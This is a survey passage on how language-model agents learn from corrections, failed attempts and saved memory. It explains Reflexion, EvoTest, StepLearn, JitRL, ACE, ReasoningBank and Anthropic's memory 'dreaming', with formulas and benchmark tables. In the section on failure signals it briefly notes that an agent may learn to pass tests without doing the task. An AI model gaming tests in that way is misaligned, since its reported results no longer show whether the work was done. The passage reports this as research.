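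Users' corrections also improve work by standards that users share. Wang and colleagues counted a criterion as shared if more than 60% of the other users' lists for the same task also covered it. For charts, the adapted agents gained 6.1% on shared criteria with notes and 8.8% with weight updates, and gained more on personal criteria. Agents that had learned only to please one person would not be expected to improve on shared criteria. For abstracts, the shared gains were just 0.3% and 1.9%, so most of what those agents learned was individual taste. The tests with planted errors also showed improvement beyond individual taste, since comments from simulated users led models to fix real faults.

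The two bodies of evidence concern different kinds of statement. "Change the specification instead of the generated file" is an instruction about how to work, which the developer has the authority to give. "Those test failures are harmless" is a factual claim that may be false, and the agent can investigate it. If the agent saves that claim as a rule, it may ignore real failures for months. A safer note would record who made the claim, when, and about which tests, so that a later session can check it.

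Mao and colleagues tested mitigations on one model, MiniMax-M3, and their results support controlling what agents save. With one of the agent systems, the failure rate on related questions fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user retracted the claim in conversation. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8%. But that last instruction applies to every note, including the rule about generated files, and Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful personalisation remained.

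## Learning from failed attempts

A user who corrects an agent usually says what was wrong, but a failed attempt often shows only that something went wrong. The agent then has to work out which of its actions caused the failure, what it should have done instead and whether the lesson applies beyond that attempt. However, failures are plentiful, and an agent can learn from them without taking up a user's time.

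### What different failures reveal

Suppose the coding agent renames the field `user_name` to `login` and misses one reference to the old name. The table lists the signals it might receive, from most to least informative.

| Signal | Example | What the agent learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test | "For user 17, expected `ada`, got nothing" | A case that goes wrong and the result it should produce |
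| Error message | "Unknown field `user_name`, line 88" | Where the program stopped, which may not be where the mistake is |
| Score | 47 of 50 tests pass | How close the attempt came, and later whether a change helped |
| Bare fail | "Build failed" | That something is wrong |
| The model's own judgement | "I may have missed a reference" | Nothing new about the world, though the guess may be right |

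Text feedback can be much more useful to an agent than a numerical score. *EvoTest* gives the example of an agent in a text adventure game that keeps trying to walk west. The game displays "You can't go that way" and awards no points. Most useful moves earn no points either, so the score hardly distinguishes the mistake from good play, but the message shows exactly what went wrong.

The quality of a test depends on who wrote it, so an agent that writes its own tests can be misled by them. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote tests for programming problems and revised its code until the tests passed. On one set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On another set, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. A test that wrongly passes does more damage than one that wrongly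 fails, because the agent submits the faulty program instead of revising it. Separately, an agent may learn to pass tests without doing the task.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to an attempt's success or failure. Shinn and colleagues give a short trace that shows why this is hard. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching several drawers, it finds both a mug and a lamp at desk 1. It takes the mug to desk 2, which has no lamp, tries twice to switch the lamp on there, and fails the task.

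The usual way to spread a reward over earlier steps is the discounted return,

$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{u-t} r_u,$$

where $r_u$ is the reward at step $u$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards that come later. The table applies it to the end of the trace with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the third column the only reward is −1 for the final failure. The fourth column contains invented scores for each step, on the scale from −3 to +3 that Li, Lin and colleagues use in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a language model scores each step after a web task ends.

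| Action | Result | Return from a bare fail | Score for the step | Return from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the mug from desk 1 | The agent has the mug | −0.66 | +2 | −1.8 |
| Go to desk 1 | Nothing, since it is already there | −0.73 | 0 | −4.2 |
| Go to desk 2 | No lamp here | −0.81 | −3 | −4.7 |
| Use the lamp | Nothing | −0.90 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Use the lamp | Nothing | −1.00 | −1 | −1.0 |

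If the only feedback is that the attempt failed, the last action, using the lamp, gets the most blame, although it was a good idea in the wrong place. The scores move most of the blame to leaving desk 1, but some still falls on taking the mug, which was correct. An agent can remove that error only by comparing attempts. If it takes the mug both when it succeeds and when it fails, then taking the mug does not explain the difference in outcome.

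A language model can also read the trace of a failed attempt and explain the failure in words. In one example, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug first, then used the lamp and succeeded. It succeeded because it remembered where the lamp was, and the order it had blamed didn't matter. If it had saved "always find the lamp first" as a rule for later tasks, it would have kept the mistaken part of its explanation.

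Locating a mistake seems harder for models than repairing it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reports that the models of the time could correct faulty reasoning once someone told them where the error was. An error message with a line number is therefore valuable even without a suggested fix.

### From a written diagnosis to a new configuration

Reflexion, the method behind the mug trace, turns each failure into advice for the next attempt. An actor model attempts the task, and an evaluator (a program, a rule or another model) scores the attempt. A reflection model then reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short diagnosis. The harness adds the diagnosis to the actor's context, which holds only the latest one to three diagnoses.

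On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues had the agent write a diagnosis of what went wrong whenever it got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. The agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 rounds, while an agent that started again each time without a diagnosis stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. On questions that required reasoning over several documents, a written diagnosis raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than putting the record of the last attempt in the context.

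An agent needs evidence to diagnose its failures. On 50 difficult Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first try. It solved the same share when it ran tests and retried without writing a diagnosis. When it wrote diagnoses without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept changing programs that were already correct. When it did both, it solved 68%. The changes from 60% are only four problems each, so their sizes are rough.

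Reflexion changes only the advice in the context. *EvoTest* goes further and changes most of the agent's settings. Its benchmark, J-TTL, consists of six text adventure games. The agent plays the same game over and over, with at most 110 commands per attempt, and the game returns to the same starting position each time. Over $K$ attempts with scores $R(e)$, the measure is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{K} R(e)}{K \cdot R_{\max}},$$

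the average score as a share of the highest possible one. An agent does well by improving early as well as by finishing strongly.

After each attempt, a second model called the Evolver reads the whole transcript and proposes new configurations. It rewrites the actor's instructions, records which actions earned points and which made no progress, and adjusts settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the actor's choices are. It can also rewrite the small routines that search the memory or summarise progress. A selection rule then picks one configuration for the next attempt.

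| Method | Mean of six games | Detective | Zork 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Full transcripts in the context | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Reflexion | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| EvoPrompt, which evolves only the instructions | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Reinforcement learning on the weights | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| EvoTest | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

Most agents in this table ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the one that updated its weights used the open model Qwen3-32B. When EvoTest also used Qwen3-32B throughout, its lead over that agent on three of the games shrank to 0.04 (0.35 against 0.31). In the main experiment the Evolver was OpenAI's o3, chosen for its stronger reasoning, so part of the gain came from using a stronger model to improve a cheaper one. With the small Qwen3-8B as the Evolver, the score on Detective fell from 0.94 to 0.68. Rewriting the instructions mattered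 most. Without it, the score on Detective was 0.52, whereas removing only the changes to the tool routines gave 0.91.

J-TTL measures how much an agent improves with practice at a single game, and a record of which commands earned points in that game is nearly a solution to it. Even so, Zork 1 remained hard. Deployed agents also rarely get to repeat a task from the same starting point. For example, an agent that has cancelled the wrong order in a shop can't return the shop to its earlier state and try again.

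### Using a lesson before trusting it

Reflexion and EvoTest learn only when an attempt ends, so their lessons can't help that attempt. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StepLearn, which draws lessons while the agent is still working. But a single event is weak evidence. If a web agent scrolls through hundreds of products without progress, the lesson "use the filter" is worth trying immediately, but it may be poor advice on other pages.

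StepLearn separates using a lesson from keeping it. When an action produces an error, a visible change or a run of steps without progress, a small auxiliary model may write a hypothesis with three parts: a condition, a recommended action and a prediction of what the agent should observe. For example, the hypothesis might be that when a results page is long, the agent should apply the filter and see the list change. One copy of the hypothesis can guide the next action and is deleted when the episode (one attempt at a task) ends. StepLearn tests the other copy before keeping it.

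The agent cannot read a hypothesis on trial. In a later episode, when the agent happens to choose the same type of action in a similar setting, StepLearn records the prediction before the action runs and a program checks it afterwards. The episode that produced the hypothesis does not count, and every other episode supplies at most one verdict. If $n$ episodes have given a clear verdict and $n^+$ of them supported the prediction, StepLearn promotes the hypothesis to lasting memory when

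$$n^+ \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad n^+ \ge 0.67\,n.$$

A hypothesis passes after two supporting verdicts in a row. With two in favour and one against, it narrowly misses the threshold of 2.01 (0.67 × 3) and needs another supporting verdict.

Zhao and colleagues gave each agent five attempts at each of 155 web tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark and 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agents carried their memory from one attempt to the next. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

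| Method | Web tasks, GPT-5-mini | Household tasks, GPT-5-mini | Web tasks, Qwen3.5-35B | Household tasks, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning across attempts | 46.5 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| Reflexion | 47.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 68.4 |
| EvoTest | 55.6 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| StepLearn | 59.9 | 84.0 | 57.8 | 88.1 |

StepLearn's advantage often appeared before any task was repeated. With GPT-5-mini, it solved 85.1% of the household tasks on the first attempt, 16.4 points more than EvoTest, and its success rate stayed between 81% and 86% on later attempts. It was learning during the attempt and from earlier tasks, which is closer to ordinary work than replaying one game. When it could learn only at the end of each episode, its success rate on web tasks fell by 3.3 points with GPT-5-mini and 8.0 points with Qwen3.5-35B.

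The evidence for the trial period is thinner. None of the three ablations (tests with one component removed) removes it, so its contribution is unknown. The trial checks only whether the predicted change follows an action of that type, not whether agents that follow the advice do better than agents that ignore it, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. Continuing to check lessons after promotion does seem to matter. Without the mechanism that drops unhelpful lessons, average success on household tasks with GPT-5-mini was 76.4% instead of 84.0%. Most of the loss came late, when success fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth.

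### Learning how to draw lessons

Reflexion, EvoTest and StepLearn use hand-written procedures for drawing lessons. Lou and colleagues set out to replace such procedures with a meta-prompt, an instruction that tells one model how to revise another model's instructions after each attempt. Their method, Meta-TTL, runs a full series of attempts on a training task, then has a model criticise how the lessons were drawn and propose a revised meta-prompt.

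Some of the validation tasks are much easier to improve on than others. To stop these from dominating the choice between the old and new versions, Meta-TTL measures each change against the usual spread of scores on that task. Its balanced improvement score simplifies to

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} \frac{s_h^{\text{new}} - s_h^{\text{old}}}{\sigma_h},$$

where $s_h$ is the score on task $h$, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of past scores on it, and $n$ is the number of tasks. Suppose a revision gains 0.20 on a task where scores usually vary by 0.20 and loses 0.06 where they vary by 0.03. Its average raw score rises by 0.07, but its BIS is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so Meta-TTL rejects it.

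Lou and colleagues tested the result on the six J-TTL games, three of which they had used for training. Each agent used Gemini 3 Flash as the actor and had six attempts, with later attempts counting more toward the score.

| Agent | Training games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Reflexion | 0.173 | 0.241 |
| Same design with an unoptimised meta-prompt | 0.215 | 0.286 |
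| EvoTest | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| Meta-TTL | 0.396 | 0.414 |

The unoptimised version is the most useful comparison because it used the same models in the same arrangement. The search alone raised the score on unseen games from 0.286 to 0.414. On the training games, Reflexion did worse than an agent that learned nothing, so diagnosing every failure can make an agent perform worse when it has only a few attempts.

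The search produced meta-prompts with sensible rules for learning. Under one rule, the reviser must distinguish bad guidance from guidance that the actor did not follow. If the actor repeats a forbidden action, repeating the prohibition is unlikely to help. Under another, the reviser must record the conditions under which a finding held whenever it keeps that finding. Finding such a meta-prompt cost between $30 and $70 per benchmark and took 205 to 350 series of attempts. It also requires training tasks that a program can score.

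### Changing the odds of each action

An agent can ignore good advice even after reading it. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL) avoids this by changing the probabilities of the actions the model proposes, without changing the model's weights. The model generates several candidate actions and scores each one using either its internal probabilities or confidence ratings it writes out. JitRL then raises the probabilities of actions that did well in similar situations and lowers the others.

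How far should the odds move? Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the model's probability for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let the advantage $A(s,a)$ be how much better that action does than the average in that situation. Li and colleagues look for new probabilities $\pi'$ that favour actions with a high advantage without straying too far from the model's own choices:

$$\max_{\pi'} \; \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \; - \; \beta \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

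The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away. The new probabilities must also add up to 1. Adding a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi'(a \mid s)$ to zero gives

$$A(s,a) - \beta\left(\log \pi'(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s) + 1\right) + \mu = 0.$$

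Solving for $\log \pi'(a \mid s)$ leaves $\log \pi(a \mid s) + A(s,a)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials turns the constant into a common factor, so

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Li and colleagues write $\beta$ for the reciprocal of this price, so their formula has $\beta A$ in place of $A/\beta$.

JitRL calculates each action's advantage from memory. After each attempt, it stores every situation with the action taken and the return that followed. In a new situation, it retrieves the most similar stored ones and averages all their returns to estimate the situation's value. It also averages the returns for each action separately. An action's advantage is its own average minus the overall average.

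One of the tasks in their tests is to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model prefers to click "Catalog", but the reviews are under "Marketing". Suppose it gives these options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and JitRL retrieves four similar situations: two clicks on "Catalog" with a return of 0 and two on "Marketing" with a return of 1. The overall average is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$:

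| Action | Model's probability | Advantage | Probability × exp(A/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221 | 0.17 |
| Marketing | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 | 0.83 |

With a higher $\beta$ of 2, the new probabilities would be 0.48 and 0.52, so the agent would still choose "Catalog" almost half the time.

The formula is exact, but the advantages that go into it are estimates. They depend on a language model to score each step and on a similarity measure to pick the right examples from the past. Li and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of relevant examples of every action grows without limit. In two of their games, the method worked best with 8 to 14 retrieved examples.

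On WebArena, a larger set of web tasks, JitRL solved 51.4% on the fifth attempt, compared with 36.3% for an agent that did not learn and 43.0% for the best other method. Much of the gain came from the retrieved experience. On the shop administration site, the average success rate was 39.5% without learning, 48.4% when the same experience was added to the context as text, and 52.3% when JitRL adjusted the probabilities. JitRL did much worse when Zhao and colleagues ran it as a competitor to StepLearn. With GPT-5-mini on WebArena-Lite, it solved 43.9%, compared with 46.5% for an agent that did not learn. The two teams used different setups, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so neither result is enough to establish how well JitRL works.

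### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

Often no test, score or error message is available, and the model can only assess its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that this self-assessment is not enough to correct reasoning. They asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. In a separate condition, a program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched.

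| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds alone | With a program that stops at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The program reports only a pass or fail, but this reverses the result because it stops the model from changing answers that are already right. It also makes the method look better than it is, since even random guessing would correct some wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of help. Their experiments also suggested that extra attempts are more useful when the model answers independently each time and the most common answer is chosen. On the maths questions,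 this approach reached 88.2% with nine answers, while a debate between copies of the model reached 83.0% with the same number.

Whether a second look pays depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open-weight models and separated the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, from the harm rate, the share of right answers that it spoils. If $p$ is the accuracy of the first answers, the change in accuracy is

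$$\Delta = (1-p) \times \text{recovery rate} - p \times \text{harm rate}.$$

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to yes-or-no questions about short texts, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and replaced only 5.4% of its right ones with wrong ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so revision corrected 122 answers, made 159 wrong and lowered accuracy by about one point. If only half of its first answers had been right, the same two rates would have raised accuracy by about 15 points. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on these questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

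Whether self-correction helps also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles in which the model must find values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Revision without outside help removed about 66% of the errors on average and never turned more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The strongest models tested, from Google's Gemini Pro line, improved on every benchmark, but usually only slightly because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

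Part of the weakness seems to come from the mistake being in the model's own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models treat errors in their own output with how they treat identical errors supplied by someone else, and calls the difference a blind spot. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), were not trained to reason at length. Forcing the models to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3% on average, so they could recognise many of these errors but did not look for them unprompted. *Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing the work in a fresh session, so that the model reads it as if it came from someone else.

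These results weaken the claim that models cannot correct themselves, but they support the reasoning behind it. Self-correction works when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions, but it is risky when the model has only doubts to go on and its first answer is usually right. For a coding agent, running the tests is usually the clear choice, because it takes little effort and GPT-4 made its Rust programs worse when it revised them without tests.

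### Why avoiding past failures is not enough

An agent can use a record of its failures to avoid repeating them, but the record doesn't show which untried methods would work. Once the agent finds a method that partly works, it may avoid known mistakes by repeating that method indefinitely. Shinn and colleagues saw Reflexion stall in this way on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Across 100 shopping requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four rounds, and its diagnoses of its failures were not helpful. The researchers think it succeeded in ALFWorld, another simulation, because ALFWorld shows which actions are possible, whereas in WebShop the agent had to come up with better search queries.

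JitRL's arithmetic shows the same problem. Suppose all four retrieved attempts clicked "Catalog" and failed with a return of 0. The average returns for the situation and for "Catalog" are then both 0, so the advantage of "Catalog" is also 0. The agent learns nothing from the four failures because it has no better action to compare them with. JitRL therefore sometimes gives an untried action a bonus of $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of retrieved attempts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the bonus is 0.25, which raises the probability of "Marketing" from 0.40 to 0.52. The bonus shrinks as the agent retrieves more attempts from similar situations.

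EvoTest applies a similar idea to whole configurations. It chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{1+n}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the configuration's average score so far, $n$ is the number of times the agent has used it, $N$ is the total number of attempts, and $\beta$ here sets the appetite for exploring. Suppose that after five attempts one configuration has averaged 0.60 over four tries and another scored 0.50 on its only try. With $\beta = 0.5$ their values are 0.88 and 0.95, so the agent gives the newer one another chance. Had it scored 0.30, its value would be 0.75 and the agent would go back to the older one. When the researchers replaced this rule with one that always took the best average, the score on Detective fell from 0.94 to 0.68. The agent would commit itself to a configuration that had been lucky once, then fail with it repeatedly.

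How much an agent loses by exploring depends on when it explores. One of the meta-prompts that Lou and colleagues' search produced tells the agent to keep its best known approach and to place uncertain experiments where a failure would lose the fewest points. In a game, the agent would collect the safe points before opening an unfamiliar door. A coding agent can do something similar by trying an unfamiliar build script in a separate copy of the repository, where a mistake wastes a few minutes but leaves the team's files unchanged.

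## What the agent saves and how it finds it again

After a failed build, an agent can save the full record of the attempt, a sentence about what went wrong, or a script that prevents the same mistake. These options differ in what they leave out and in how much context they take up later. In a later session, the agent also has to find the lesson among hundreds of other entries, often without any sign that a relevant one exists.

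### Five forms of saved experience

The table shows five ways to keep the lesson about generated files.

| Form | In the repository | What it leaves out | Room in the context | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Every command and output from the session with the bad edit | Any hint of which step mattered | Thousands of tokens | A later session copies the bad steps along with the good ones |
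| Reflection | "I edited a generated file because I skipped its first line" | Most of the attempt | A few sentences | The diagnosis blames the wrong step |
| Rule | "If a file's first line marks it as generated, change the specification and run the script" | The case behind the rule | One line | The rule is too broad or too narrow |
| Workflow | Find the specification, change the field, run the script, run the tests | What to do when a step fails | A short list | A step that suited one task does not suit the next |
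| Runnable code | A script that changes the specification and regenerates the files | Cases its author did not foresee | One line to call it | A bug has the same effect on every run |

Trajectories require the least judgement to save, and keeping them can help a lot. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) tested agents that saved their own successful trajectories and retrieved the most relevant ones as examples at each decision. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, success on test tasks rose from 73% to 89%, a bigger improvement than replacing the model, GPT-4o-mini, with the larger GPT-4o. The gains were smaller on Wordcraft, a game of combining ingredients (55% to 64%), and on InterCode-SQL, a set of database queries (75% to 79%). ALFWorld's tasks follow a handful of patterns, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting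 it away, so a saved trajectory is often nearly a template for a new task.

Long records, however, are harder for models to use. *GenericAgent* (2026) explains that models have more trouble using information in the middle of a long context than at either end, and that irrelevant text competes with useful text for the model's attention. A short rule largely avoids both problems, but whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter later.

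Code can be more useful than advice when the same kind of task returns. On Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles, *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that skills containing general advice saved nothing, while keeping one runnable program per task saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could save.

### ACE: adding entries instead of rewriting the notes

A model that rewrites its whole notes file after each task can keep the notes short, but it may lose most of what it has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications such as email that agents operate by writing code. An agent using an earlier method had 18,282 tokens of notes at step 60 and an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7%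 achieved without any notes. The researchers call this context collapse. They also say that repeated revision tends to produce short, generic advice, such as an instruction to write tests for the code.

Their method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of content, and two counters for how often it helped and how often it misled the agent. ACE updates the playbook in five steps:

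1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and points out which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the trajectory and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed. It can revise them over several rounds.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few compact new entries or corrections, called a delta.
4. An ordinary program merges the delta into the playbook. It adds new entries at the end and updates existing ones in place, so no language model rewrites the rest.
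5. A clean-up step compares the entries' embeddings (vectors like CIPHER's) and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context.

In the repository, the rule about generated files might be recorded as helpful six times and misleading zero times. If it later stops the agent from editing a file that the team now maintains by hand, the misleading count rises to one, and the Curator can add the exception to that entry without changing the others.

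On AppWorld, the agent without ACE averaged 42.4% across four measures of success. ACE raised accuracy by up to 17.1 points using only feedback from running the code, without correct answers. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the improvement did not come from using a stronger model to guide a weaker one, as it partly did in EvoTest. ACE outperformed other adaptation methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis. It also cut adaptation time by an average of 86.9% because it makes small edits instead of full rewrites.

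The counters are weaker evidence than they look, because they record which entries the Generator marks as useful, and ACE does not repeat the task without an entry to see whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues also argue that models work better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. That may hold for a playbook about one set of applications, where most entries are relevant to most tasks. But an agent with several years of notes on unrelated projects has to select some of them before the model reads them.

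### ReasoningBank: retrieving strategies from successes and failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrieves a few entries for each task instead of showing the agent all of them. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and content that gives a strategy or a warning without the details of the original attempt. For the shop administration task in the previous section, the title might be "Look beyond the obvious menu", and the content might be advice to check related menus before searching one exhaustively.

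When a task arrives, the harness finds the most similar past tasks by comparing embeddings and adds the entries saved from them to the agent's instructions. After the attempt, a language model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and adds them to the store. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept this last step simple, without merging or deleting entries.

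The table gives success rates, in percent, on WebArena for ReasoningBank and two other forms of memory. One stored raw trajectories, and the other stored workflows from successful attempts.

| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank with five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
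| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

In the last column, the agent makes five attempts at each task and compares them before saving anything. A pattern that appears in several successful attempts is more likely to be a cause of success than one that appears only once. Making five attempts also takes several times as much work as making one.

ReasoningBank also cut the average number of steps per task from 9.7 to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Workflows were less dependable. They lowered success on tasks that involved several websites from 10.3% to 3.4% with one Gemini model and from 6.9% to 3.4% with the other, though there were few such tasks. A fixed routine learned on one site may not fit a task that crosses into another.

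ReasoningBank's main weakness is the judge. If the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the system extracts a strategy from that attempt and stores it as proven, and nothing in the basic design removes it later.

### Anthropic's four layers of memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes a system that combines several forms of memory. The company defines memory as what an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions. This excludes changes to weights, learning within one conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises older parts of a conversation to free up context.

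The bottom layer is the transcripts, the original records of what the user asked and what the agent did and saw. The second layer is notes that the agent chose to write. The third organises what the agent knows, for example as a wiki of linked pages on different topics. The top layer is injected context, a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. For our coding agent, the transcript contains the bad edit, the note contains the rule, a wiki page explains how the repository produces its files, and a line of injected context points to that page.

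When an agent saves a note, it has to predict what will be useful later. Anthropic tested this on a database task from Continual Learning Bench, in which the agent answers a series of questions and learns the correct answer after each one. Every question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean summary of the research, gives the average rewards. With memory, Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The older Opus 5 gained more, rising from 0.564 to about 0.82, but still scored slightly lower than the newer models.

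*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the notes differed from model to model. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it and saving a rule with the reason for believing it.

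Older models needed more help to use their notes. Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering about nine times in ten without being asked, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its explanations raised its score from 0.364 to 0.641 (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). Detailed instructions could harm the performance of stronger models. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory.

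The models also played Pokémon Red, a much longer task. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress, while Claude Fable 5 had written ten files and won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 had made a file for every battle, item and character it met, and many of these files soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position.

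Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from better notes. Some of its rules rested on thin evidence. After seven failed attempts to catch a creature called Magikarp, it changed the timing of its button presses and caught one. It then saved a rule to change the timing whenever three throws fail. Catching depends partly on luck, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

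### Dreaming: reviewing memory between sessions

It is hard to predict during a task which details will matter later, and an agent may write down something false. Anthropic addresses this with "dreaming", a separate process that runs between sessions, compares the notes with the original transcripts, corrects mistakes and reorganises what remains. The idea builds on "sleep-time compute", a proposal from the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, to use a model's idle time to prepare for later requests.

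In the Pokémon runs, Claude saved a false note about Mount Moon, which the player has to cross from west to east. The note wrongly placed a landmark, the Pokémon Center, on the eastern side. Claude left the building believing it had already crossed the mountain, and marked the crossing as done. Near the western entrance, a one-way drop sends anyone who takes it back to the earlier road. With this note in its memory, Claude fell back to that road three times and never reached the next city.

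Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. It found that the note contradicted the transcript and rewrote the note. Claude then crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a single case, but it is good evidence that the note made the difference, since the correction was the main thing that changed. The correction depended on the transcript recording where the building really was, because dreaming can't correct a false belief if the transcript contains no evidence against it.

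Anthropic also used dreaming to build a wiki from about 350,000 internal files (420 million tokens) of Stainless, a software company it had acquired. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the sources. The researchers then asked 25 questions and counted how many grading criteria the answers met.

| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
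|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions of dreaming | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Wiki and search, at the start of dreaming | 54% |
| Wiki and search, best result | 61% |

Used together with search, the wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions had used 200,000 tokens, the total would be 25.6 million, and the token savings alone would offset that only after 1,280 questions. The eight-point gain over search is a rough estimate because the test had only 25 questions.

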